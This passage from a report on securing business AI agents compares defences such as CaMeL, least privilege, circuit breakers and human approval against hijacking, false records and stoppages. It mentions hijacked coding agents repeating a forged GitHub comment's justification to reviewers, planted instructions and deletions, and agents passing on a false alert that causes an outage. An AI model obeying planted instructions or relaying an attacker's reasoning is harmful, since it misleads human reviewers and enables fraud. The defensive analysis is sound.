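OWASP recommends AI-generated explanations to help people decide faster, but these could make reviews less reliable. A hijacked agent may repeat the attacker's justification, as the coding agents did with the forged GitHub comment. Showing reviewers the original invoice, the purchase order and the old account number would be slower but safer.

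Systems like Prudentia leave people with fewer decisions, which may let them consider each one more carefully. However, Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent would need and assumed that a person would grant them, so their results do not show whether people make better decisions.

### Where the protections conflict

Defences have been tested most thoroughly against hijacking. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 30 covered attacks on integrity, four on confidentiality and two on availability. Most of the 30 were about hijacking an agent's goals or actions, so they provide less evidence about defences against false business records than readers might expect from 30 papers on integrity. The ratings below are judgements based on how each defence works and on the available tests.

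| Defence | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking outgoing data | Strong | Little | Little; can block legitimate replies |
| Training and detectors | Partial | Partial | Partial; false alarms and refusals stop work |
| CaMeL and FIDES, with suitable policies | Strong against planted instructions | Strong against planted steps, weak against false values | Can stop planted deletions; block some harmless tasks |
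| Checking plans for required steps | Little | Partial; can require a check before a change | Partial; catches plans that leave work unfinished |
| Least privilege and least agency | Strong for data the agent cannot read | Strong for records it cannot change | Strong for data it cannot delete |
| Confirmation through a second channel | Little | Strong for the detail confirmed | Delays the change |
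| Source labels and checks on memory | Little | Partial; help to find and stop false facts | Can shorten recovery |
| Limits on spending and tool calls | Little | Cap the loss | Stop loops; can also stop legitimate work |
| Circuit breakers | Partial; can interrupt a leak | Partial; can interrupt a series of false changes | Limit damage by stopping work |
| Staged commits and rollback | None once data has left | Strong for records, none for completed payments | Strong against deletion; add delay |
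| Human approval | Partial | Partial; depends on independent evidence | Can prevent deletion; adds delay |

Blocking outgoing data does little to protect integrity, because an invoice agent that cannot send email can still change bank account details. For this reason, Meta's Rule of Two covers both sending data out and changing records.

Confidentiality can also conflict with integrity. Letting the payment agent read purchase orders to check supplier numbers would expose negotiated prices to one more agent. The company can avoid this by having ordinary code make the comparison and return only "match" or "no match". OWASP recommends both deleting old information from memory and keeping versions for recovery, which creates a similar conflict. Deleting information sooner leaves less to steal, but may erase the last correct copy of a supplier record.

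Stopping whenever something looks doubtful protects integrity but reduces availability. Suppose a company receives 100 good invoices a day and a check wrongly flags 1% of them. If the company holds only the flagged invoices, it delays an average of one a day. If it stops all payments until an employee has resolved each doubt, it will stop payments unnecessarily on 63% of days. An attacker could cause a stoppage every day by sending one suspicious invoice a day.

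Automated responses can spread such a stoppage beyond accounts. In another of Sotiropoulos' examples, a security agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and other agents accept its alert and disconnect systems, causing an outage. A stop should therefore cover only what the evidence justifies. If one supplier's account number is doubtful, the company can hold payments to that supplier and keep paying the other 399.
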